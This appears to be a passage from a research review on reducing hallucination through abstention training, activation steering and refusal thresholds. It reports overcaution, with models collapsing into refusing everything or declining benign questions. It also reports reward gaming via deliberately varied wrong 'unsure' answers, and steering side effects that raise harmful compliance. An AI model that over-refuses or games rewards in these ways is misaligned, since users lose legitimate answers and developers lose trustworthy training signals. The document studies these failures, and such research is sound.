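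Other results suggest that both the payoffs and learning from fresh attempts matter. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama on fixed pairs of a better and a worse reply, where "I don't know" was the better reply to questions the model could not answer. With documents to consult, that model still answered 51.1% of the questions wrongly on average, compared with 18.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. They then tested the CRAG-trained models on grade-school arithmetic problems. The R-Tuning model declined to answer 91.3% of them, which is the memorised refusal that critics of supervised fine-tuning fear. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved slightly more problems than the model without this training.

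The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, then answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being right, is above (1 + *a*)/2. Their values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for *a* therefore put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. As the formula predicts, the model abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions, while its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that setting rewards.

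### Rewarding the model for judging its own answers

TruthRL's reward depends on whether an answer is right. An and Xu add a reward for whether the model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. The model writes ten replies to a question, each containing a short answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention. A second model groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" reply earns the confidence reward if at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and an "unsure" reply earns it if fewer do.

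Suppose seven replies name Canberra as the capital of Australia and three name Sydney. "Canberra, sure" and "Sydney, unsure" would both earn the confidence reward, whereas semantic entropy gives the whole question a single score. Both methods would treat a mistake that the model keeps repeating as knowledge, so An and Xu add a separate reward for matching the answer key. When they set the weight of this second reward to zero, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

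Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on Pararel, a set of factual statements with a blank to fill in, and tested on Pararel and three sets they had not been trained on. The table gives Llama's scores on the paper's combined measure of helpfulness and truthfulness.

| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
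| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Semantic confidence reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on the kind of question it had trained on and fell far behind elsewhere. The middle two rows are the most informative because both methods used the same training data. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse on Pararel and much better on the other three sets, which is good evidence that the training method helps caution carry over to new questions. On Natural Questions, however, both methods reduced the share of questions that Llama got right, from 37.1% to 21.7% under the semantic confidence reward and to 10.8% under R-Tuning.

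### Collapse into "I don't know"

Critics object that a model can learn to abstain instead of attempting answers, because abstaining is safe. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward and found that, early in training, most of the groups of sampled replies that could affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In every such group, abstaining earns an above-average reward and so becomes more probable, apparently even on questions that the model could have answered. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. Learning then stops, because all the replies in a group earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Wei and colleagues used batches of 64 without reporting such a collapse, so the collapse must depend on more than the reward.

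A poor grader can cause the same failure. When Wei and colleagues replaced their grading model with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and answered almost none of the rest correctly. A rule that marks correct answers wrong because of unexpected wording makes answering look riskier than it is. If these errors fall mainly on one category of question, the model can stop answering that category entirely.

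*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its theory of collapse a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Even when a payoff makes well-judged abstention the best policy, training can fail to reach it. The paper also argues that the penalty for straying from the starting point can stop working once the model always abstains, leaving nothing in training to move it back toward answering.

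KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. If any sampled reply to a question is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The estimate of what the model knows is therefore updated as the model changes during training. Wei and colleagues had tried rewarding abstention on questions that the model could not answer before training, and found that this made TruthRL slightly worse, perhaps because the labels became outdated.

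In KARL's first stage, half of the questions use the new reward, and the other half use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On that second half, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, so the model can get better at answering before it learns to be cautious. The second stage applies the new reward to every question. When the first stage instead used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions to reward.

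On Natural Questions, the untrained Llama model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. TruthRL's reward changed this to 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, and KARL to 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. Gao and colleagues consider KARL the better balance, but that depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL's reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gave 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so it scores worse even when the penalty equals the credit (*k* = 1). KARL probably leads the model to answer more often because, once any sampled reply to a question is right, its reward penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention, so the model loses nothing by guessing on that question.

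Other proposals adjust the reward for abstaining directly. *TIAR* (2026) bases it on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. The reward is 0 at a success rate of one half, so the threshold stays at 50%, but the model loses more reward for a wrong decision on either side of it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search the web, also ties the reward to the question's difficulty. It then subtracts a penalty based on the refusal rate that the model's estimated ability would justify across a batch, to correct the model if it starts to decline everything.

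### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can also suppress abstention. Many developers train models on mathematics problems and reward only correct solutions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way on about 40,000 competition problems. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or none. The researchers call this loss the "hallucination tax".

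To remedy this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made from solvable problems. For instance, it changed "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". "I don't know" earned 1 on the unanswerable problems and 0 on the others, where a correct solution earned 1. This is close to setting the reward by category, with answerable and unanswerable problems as the categories.

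After this training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and Llama 3.1 8B declined 79%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4%, and needed at least 30% of its training problems to be unanswerable before it learned to decline. Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school arithmetic and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems. Accuracy fell further when more of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems was 25%, compared with 36% when none were.

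Song and colleagues also report that this behavior extended to factual questions. Qwen declined 99% of a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. The training also probably rewarded "I don't know" on some problems that had answers, since two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% to be correct.

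The reward also makes the model more willing to give up on hard problems. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, so the model should abstain when *q* > *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is about 47% for an easy problem with *p* = 0.9, but only about 17% for a hard one with *p* = 0.2. A developer can counter this by penalizing unnecessary abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compares penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for abstaining on answerable questions. Without a penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions.

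A fixed reward also fixes how confident the model must be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty corresponds to a single threshold, so a developer who later wants a different one generally has to retrain the model or keep several versions. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the model's confidence scores against several tolerances for error at once, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tests training with the threshold stated in the prompt.

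## The case for steering the model's activations only on chosen questions

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, while activation steering leaves them unchanged. Developers find a direction in the model's activations associated with a behaviour, such as declining to answer, and shift the activations in that direction while the model runs, but only for questions of the chosen kind. To change when or how the model is steered, they swap the vector or adjust a threshold.

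### How to make a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list is 4,096 numbers long. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Developers usually make and use one as follows:

1. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour, for instance prompts that the model declines and prompts that it answers.
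2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set and subtract: **v** = mean(**h**<sub>declines</sub>) − mean(**h**<sub>answers</sub>).
4. While the model writes, replace the activations **h** at that layer with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength.

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (4, 1) on the prompts it declines and (1, 1) on those it answers, **v** would be (3, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would then move a new prompt's activations from (1, 2) to (2.5, 2). Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, but the vector also includes any other difference between the two sets. If most of the declined prompts are about medicine, part of the vector will relate to medicine.

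The steering strength, α, needs careful tuning. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to narcissism. As they raised α, a behaviour typically grew stronger and then faded, while the replies steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question. Over all trials, the steered replies scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, whereas Llama and a larger OpenAI model scored about 80 when prompted for the behaviour instead. Steering worked best on dispositions such as personality traits and badly on imitating Marie Curie, which also requires knowledge, so it is not a way to supply missing facts. Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase.

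A vector that works on average can also fail on particular inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), notes that steering has little effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun compared 36 behaviours and found steering more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, which a developer can check before using a vector. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found that the distance between the two sets of examples was not a useful predictor.

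### One vector for the condition, another for the behaviour

Plain steering affects every prompt. With a refusal vector switched on, a small Qwen model declined even to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, where they propose using a second vector to control when the first one applies. Their method, CAST, has four parts.

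To find the behaviour vector v, the researchers took 100 ordinary instructions and attached to each 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") and 100 of a compliant reply ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations over these openings, centred them on their mean and took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. When the two sets of activations lie far apart, this direction runs roughly from one to the other, so it is similar to the vector found by subtracting one set's average from the other's.

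The **condition vector c** is made in the same way, but from the prompts alone, with prompts of the chosen kind in one set and all other prompts in a second set. It captures what the user is asking about, regardless of the reply.

**The gate.** As the model reads a prompt, the method compares its activations with **c** and adds **v** only if the comparison passes a threshold θ:

**h**′ = **h** + *f*(sim(**h**, proj<sub>**c**</sub> **h**)) · α · **v**

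Here proj<sub>**c**</sub> **h** is the part of **h** that lies along **c**, or ((**c** · **h**)/(**c** · **c**)) **c**. Sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *f* is 1 if the similarity exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. If **c** is (1, 0) and θ is 0.5, a prompt with activations (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6, so *f* is 1 and the model is steered. A prompt with activations (1, 7) has a similarity of about 0.14, so *f* is 0 and the model runs without steering.

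A search over the training prompts picks the layer and threshold that best separate the two sets, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. The researchers also pass the projection through a squashing function, which they say makes the gate more predictable. For Hermes 2 Pro, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the search chose layer 7 and opened the gate at similarities below 0.048. Once the gate opens, the method adds **v** for the rest of the reply. Most of these experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

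Lee and colleagues first used the method to make models refuse harmful requests. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions that they had not used to make the vectors. The table shows the percentage of each set that three of the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
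| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Refusals rose by 33 to 64 percentage points on the target prompts and by at most 2.2 points on the others. Without steering, Llama 2 Chat 13B, whose developers trained it to be cautious, refused 88.4% of the target prompts and 3.0% of the others. With the gate in place, the small Qwen model also answered the question about the euro, but the first "country" it listed was the European Union, because the gate restores the model's unsteered answer without correcting it.

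The harmless prompts were everyday requests that hardly resemble the harmful ones, so the low rates in the last column are little evidence of how the method handles questions near the edge of the category. A second experiment used prompts closer to contrast examples. The researchers took 1,300 ordinary prompts and had a model rewrite each one to include one of five topics: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice. They made a condition vector for each topic, using the other topics and the original prompts as the contrasting set. Because the rewritten prompts share their origins, the vector has to capture the topic rather than some general difference between two collections of prompts.

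A developer can combine these vectors into rules. "Refuse if the topic is hate speech or legal advice" checks two conditions and adds the refusal vector if either holds. Subtracting the vector instead makes the model less likely to refuse on a topic, though rules that suppress refusal on one topic can weaken rules that induce it on another. "Refuse unless the topic is health" uses a single condition with the comparison reversed, so it adds the refusal vector for every prompt that doesn't look like a health question. This rule also made models refuse requests on topics absent from the training prompts, such as gambling and personal finance.

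The "unless" rules worked better for some topics than others. Restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other prompts more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. Lee and colleagues think this is because hate speech differs more in meaning from the remaining topics. Their explanation suggests that it would be hard to steer a model only on the questions it is likely to hallucinate on. Questions about obscure chemists are very close in meaning to questions about famous ones, but the model should decline some questions about obscure chemists and answer those about famous ones.

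### Gates that open partway

CAST applies the full vector or nothing. Later methods keep the idea and change the gate, and all of them fit one equation:

**h**′ = **h** + *g*(**h**) · α · **v**

In CAST, *g* is 0 or 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, let it take any value in between. Their method, DSAS, trains a probe at each layer to estimate the probability that the activations come from unwanted text, and uses this probability as *g*:

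*g*(**h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from logistic regression on 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral control examples. The probe learns from activations averaged over each sentence, because nobody has labelled which words show the behaviour. But while the model runs, DSAS computes *g* separately for each token, so it can steer strongly on one token and only slightly on the next.

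The control examples serve the same purpose as contrast examples in fine-tuning. If the desired behaviour is narrow, such as a particular form of refusal, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues advise using a broad control set, because otherwise the refusals can spread to unrelated prompts. They demonstrated the method by steering a model away from bananas. One unwanted sentence gave the scientific name of the banana plant, and its control gave that of the domestic cat. On a prompt about an old man in a forest, plain steering made the model write computer code, whereas with the gate it continued the story, even at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, two gated versions switched to cheese and to other fruit. A third wrote nonsense about text files, so a gate that opens on the right prompts doesn't guarantee a sensible reply.

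The main test measured toxicity, the tendency to write abusive text. The researchers compared methods at strengths that reduced the model's fluency only slightly and lowered its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by at most 3%. These are the toxicity scores in per cent.

| Model | No steering | Vector added everywhere | CAST | Same vector, gated by DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
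| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

DSAS did best in every row, but a gate is evidently no advantage in itself. On Gemma, CAST left three times as much toxicity as a vector with no gate. On the largest model, the gap between the two gated methods is small, and CAST kept the MMLU score at 74.3%, against 73.0% for DSAS. DSAS also depends on its probe. If the probe can't distinguish the two kinds of text, its output stays near one half and DSAS steers every prompt at about half strength. Developers can skip the layers where the probe does badly, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did in the banana test.

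Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, gate the single numbers inside the vector. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B shifts all 4,096 activations, although many of them have nothing to do with the behaviour and others may already be where they should be. GAPS therefore adds two tests to each activation:

- *Does it carry any information about the behaviour?* The researchers compute how often its value on an unwanted example exceeds its value on a wanted one. If this happens about half the time, the activation can't distinguish them. With 700 examples of each, they steer only the activations for which the share falls outside roughly 39% to 61%.
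- *Does it show the unwanted behaviour now?* They fit a bell curve to its values on each set of examples, and steer it only if its current value is more probable under the unwanted curve. If an activation averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread, GAPS shifts it when it stands at 1.6 and leaves it alone at 0.4.

These tests can be added to either earlier gate. At a fixed limit on lost capability, Gemma 3 4B wrote toxic text in 6.52% of its continuations without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. Adding GAPS to CAST lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the second test. They tried only two small models and two tasks, reducing toxic text and stopping a model from mentioning things such as footballs or balloons.

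No study of these gates measured how often a model says "I don't know" to questions it would get wrong. A gate can recognise harmful requests, toxic text and bananas from the wording, so these are easier targets than gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Eleven directions with one effect

The most serious objection is that a behaviour vector for one kind of refusal, such as abstaining on unanswerable questions, may not affect that kind alone. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for the different reasons models decline questions, but steering along them did not have separate effects.

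They studied 11 kinds of refusal. Five are the categories of CoCoNot (humanizing, indeterminate, incomplete, safety and unsupported requests), and the rest include hate speech, professional advice and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they averaged the activations on at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and subtracted the average on the same number of benign prompts, which gave a direction. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. A similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are clearly different, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for requests that the model cannot fulfil.

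The researchers then steered the model along each direction in turn, with no gate, on the same 200 prompts. These came in four pools of 50:

| | Unsteered model refuses | Unsteered model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt calls for a refusal | 50 | 50 |
| Benign prompt | 50 | 50 |

By design, the unsteered model refuses half of the prompts that call for refusal and half of the benign ones, so it handles half of all prompts correctly. A selective direction would raise refusal on the prompts that call for it without raising it on the benign ones. The next table shows the results for the CoCoNot directions on three models. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts refused, first among those that call for refusal and then among benign ones.

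| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Indeterminate | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Safety | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 |
| Unsupported | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |

Refusal and over-refusal rose together in almost every case, and accuracy stayed within 3.5 points of its starting value of 50%. The other six directions showed the same pattern. At these strengths the models refuse nearly everything, which could hide a difference between directions, but Joad and colleagues also increased the strength gradually from a low value and found the same trade-off throughout.

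The style of the refusal did change with the direction. Steering along the humanizing direction produced refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human. The incomplete direction produced curt expressions of confusion, the unsupported direction produced statements about what the model cannot do, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues traced these differences to the model's internal features, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. All 11 kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each added some of its own.

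Removing a direction gave less uniform results than adding one. When the researchers removed the safety direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused about 30% to 50% of the humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported ones. Declining for lack of knowledge or information therefore seems to depend partly on something other than the safety direction.

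The experiment is a limited test of control by category. The unsteered model already refused half of the benign prompts, so those are unusually hard cases. The published rates also combine many kinds of prompt, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the humanizing direction acts more strongly on humanizing requests. The three models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones.

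Supporters of conditional steering can accept the result, because they never relied on the behaviour vector to be selective. Lee and colleagues had already reported that a refusal vector without a gate makes a model refuse indiscriminately. Adding a fixed vector shifts the model's activations in the same way for every prompt, so only the gate can make the steering selective. On this view, Joad's findings are useful because a developer doesn't need to find a single correct direction for each category and can choose the vector that produces the most suitable reply, such as an admission of ignorance instead of a warning about harm.

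But this reply depends entirely on the gate, and a developer with a reliable gate might not need steering. The system could return a fixed "I don't know" whenever the gate opens, with no risk to the model's coherence. Steering is worthwhile if the model's own answer is better than a stock phrase, for example by telling the user which detail is missing, or if weaker steering is useful when the gate is unsure. In either case, a gate for hallucination must respond to what the model knows. The probe that An and colleagues used to sort their training questions could in principle serve as one.

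### Steering against hallucination itself

Steering can also reduce hallucination directly, instead of making the model decline to answer. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A developer asks the model the same questions under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that call for its opposite. The vector is the average activation in the first case minus the average in the second. Subtracting the hallucination vector while the model runs should make it hallucinate less.

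The researchers also proposed the reverse, called preventative steering, in which the developer adds the hallucination vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A model that tends to make things up can fit some training data more easily. If the added vector already supplies that tendency, training is less likely to build it into the weights, and the tendency disappears when the developer removes the vector.

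In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested this on the problem Schulman and Gekhman had studied, fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They had another model compile 1,000 facts dated after December 2023, turned each into 20 short exchanges, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on them. Before training, the model correctly answered about 6% of questions on these facts, probably by inferring the answers from earlier events. Afterwards it correctly answered 93%, but it also hallucinated more.

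Both forms of steering brought hallucination back to its earlier level. Subtracting the vector while the model ran cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and also lowered the MMLU score. Adding it during training, called preventative steering, left accuracy at 79% and the MMLU score intact. In another test, on sound medical data that don't encourage hallucination, preventative steering reduced the hallucination score to about zero, again with almost no loss on MMLU.

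These results are encouraging, but they come from one model, and the hallucination score rests on only 20 questions, with ten replies to each. MMLU is also a poor test for over-refusal, because it asks the model to pick one of four letters. A model that had become too ready to say "I don't know" in conversation might score as well as before. Preventative steering also lacks what distinguishes steering on chosen questions from the other approaches. It changes the weights and has no gate, so the developer can't confine it to one kind of question or switch it off.

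### Side effects on safety

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied what else the hallucination vector changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on data that encourage hallucination, and added the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured both hallucination and how often each model complied with harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

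| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | At strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Training had raised the hallucination scores to between 89% and 100%, and steering only partly reduced them. Steering had a far larger effect on safety refusals, and most of that effect appeared at strengths of 1.25 or less, where hallucination had hardly changed. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed the effect on refusals.

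The shift happened to make the models safer, but preventative steering may mostly have undone damage from the training data, which had weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, harmful requests succeeded far more often after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data (61% against 8% for Llama). Another safety benchmark showed a smaller improvement, and each figure comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts. These differences may explain why hallucination returned to normal in one study and stayed high in the other.

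Steering can weaken safety too. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used vectors for traits such as self-awareness, which have no obvious connection with harmful requests, and found that all three of their models became more willing to comply with such requests. On Qwen2.5 14B, the average success rate rose from 9.0% to 26.8%. Their remedy is to learn the direction within the steering vector that does the damage, and remove it:

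**v**\* = **v** − (**r** · **v**) **r**

Here **r** is the learned direction, scaled to length 1. With the corrected vector, the rate on the same model fell to 7.5%, and the intended trait largely remained. The researchers named this method CAST, for "Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering". It is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, which has the same acronym. A developer who steers against hallucination would be wise to test safety refusals separately, in both directions.

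### Lessons from models that describe images

Some of the clearest evidence on the drawbacks of steering comes from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their descriptions often include objects that aren't in the image, and researchers can count these errors by comparing a description with a list of the objects in the image.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, examined VTI, an earlier method that adds a vector at every layer, with no gate to limit when it does so. The vector is the average difference between activations on accurate and on hallucinated descriptions. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, VTI reduced the share of short descriptions with an invented object from 14% to 9%, but it also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skill with images, from 70.2 to 56.4. When the researchers allowed the model to write longer descriptions, VTI raised the share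 with an invented object from 31% to 35%.

Wu and Shi's team blame the vector's mixed contents, and their method, REVIS, tries to purify it. They start with a vector for how the activations change when the model is given the image. Then they estimate a direction for guessing by comparing a hallucinated description with an admission of ignorance, both without an image. They remove from the first vector its component along this direction. REVIS adds the purified vector at a single layer, and only when the activations suggest that the model is relying less on the image. The share of longer descriptions with an invented object fell from 31% to 25%, and the MM-Vet score rose slightly, to 72.2.

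They also removed the gate, and the effect depended on the model. Qwen2.5-VL did equally well without it. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 34% of its descriptions without the gate and 26% with it. The older LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself endlessly without the gate. So although a gate makes steering selective, a cleaner vector can do less harm when it is applied to everything.

Repetition can also make hallucination scores misleading. A model that produces only loops or blanks names no invented objects, and at high strengths an unpurified vector reduced the hallucination score to zero in this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found a milder version of the effect in VTI at ordinary strengths. Stronger steering reduced hallucination but also made the model's descriptions shorter.

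To find out why, they held the text fixed and looked at the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. One of these tokens ends the reply. At each step *t*, they computed

margin<sub>*t*</sub> = max<sub>*y* ≠ end</sub> *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*) − *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(end)

where *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(*y*) is the score of token *y*. The margin is the lead that the best continuation has over stopping. VTI made it smaller throughout the description, so the model tended to stop sooner and had less opportunity to go wrong. Nullu, another method of this family, kept the descriptions as long as before but shifted the choice of words towards rarer ones.

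Their explanation is that VTI's vector comes from comparing the model's activations on an image with its activations on a randomly damaged copy. The damage changes the model's tendency to hallucinate, but also its choice of words and how soon it ends its answer, so the vector includes all these changes. They propose learning a disturbance that makes the model hallucinate but leaves its other predictions unchanged, and building the vector from that. Their analysis suggests that anyone steering a model that writes long answers should check how many correct statements remain, as well as how many false ones were removed.

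## The case for leaving the decision to an adjustable threshold

A fourth approach uses a threshold to decide whether the user gets an answer at all, whereas conditional steering uses one to decide when to change a model's activations. Its supporters argue that the right amount of caution depends on the use. A quiz app can tolerate wrong answers that a pharmacy can't, and both may run on the same model. They would have the model supply a score for each question and let the operator (whoever runs the service) choose the score at which the model declines to answer. The operator can later change this threshold, or set a different one for each category of question, without retraining the model.

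If the score were an accurate probability of being right, the operator could calculate the threshold from how bad a wrong answer would be, using the same formula as for rewards, and could still change the threshold after training.

### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues put the score into the model's own vocabulary. They add a "refuse" token and a "respond" token, and begin every reply in the fine-tuning data with one or the other. The model learns to produce the token first and then a reply that fits it, so the token's probability is available as soon as the model has read the question. The operator chooses a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, and the reply begins with the refuse token if

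*P*(refuse | question) > *T*

In the paper's example, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", a question with a false premise. At a low threshold, it replies that H. G. Wells wrote the novel and published it in 1897, but at a high threshold it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

A second version replaces the single refuse token with five, one for each CoCoNot category. If the most probable of the five belongs to a category the operator has selected, and its probability exceeds *T*, the reply begins with it. Otherwise the reply begins with the most probable token overall. Suppose a question gets a probability of 0.70 for the respond token, 0.20 for the unsupported token and 0.10 for the other four together. With *T* set to 0.1, the model declines if the operator has selected unsupported requests, but answers if the operator has selected only humanizing requests.

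To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples. They then evaluated it on 1,000 queries it should decline and 379 contrast queries it should answer. A larger Llama model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and its judgments matched human labels on about 91% of a sample.

They first blocked one category's token at a time. Refusals in that category fell, while refusals in the other categories changed little. The exception was humanizing requests, many of which the model still refused. It often gave these requests another category's token, because the categories overlap. A category token therefore controls the questions the model assigns to that category, which may differ from those the developer had in mind.

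They then made the model more cautious in its two weakest categories by setting *T* = 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate requests. The table gives the percentage of queries that the model declined.

| Category | Category tokens, no threshold | Threshold on two categories | Single refuse token, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing (selected) | 85.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 |
| Indeterminate (selected) | 85.6 | 93.6 | 88.5 |
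| Incomplete | 88.8 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Safety | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Unsupported | 85.4 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Contrast queries | 11.6 | 11.9 | 22.8 |

Refusals rose by 5 and 8 points in the selected categories and hardly at all on the contrast queries. The model with a single token had declined 13.3% of the contrast queries before the researchers set a threshold, and the threshold raised that rate by nearly three quarters. But refusals of unsupported requests, a category the researchers had not selected, also rose by almost 4 points. This may be a side effect of the rule, which picks the most probable token for every other category, whereas the model without a threshold samples its token from the probabilities. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same queries they used to report the results, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

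### What the contrast examples contributed

The contrast examples did more than the tokens to prevent over-refusal. Without them, the model declined 31.8% of the contrast queries, and adding a refuse token did not help (32.9%). Adding one contrast example for every ten refusals lowered the rate to 18.2% without a token, 13.3% with a single refuse token and 11.6% with category tokens.

The experiment on events past the training cutoff used as many contrast examples as refusals. When Jain and colleagues left the contrast examples out, as few as 200 refusals made the model refuse more often on trivia questions and in other CoCoNot categories. With all 2,000 refusals, the refusal rate in those other categories rose from about 40% to about 50%. It did not rise when there was one contrast example for each refusal. Without contrast examples, a refuse token limited the spread only when the training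 data contained few refusals.

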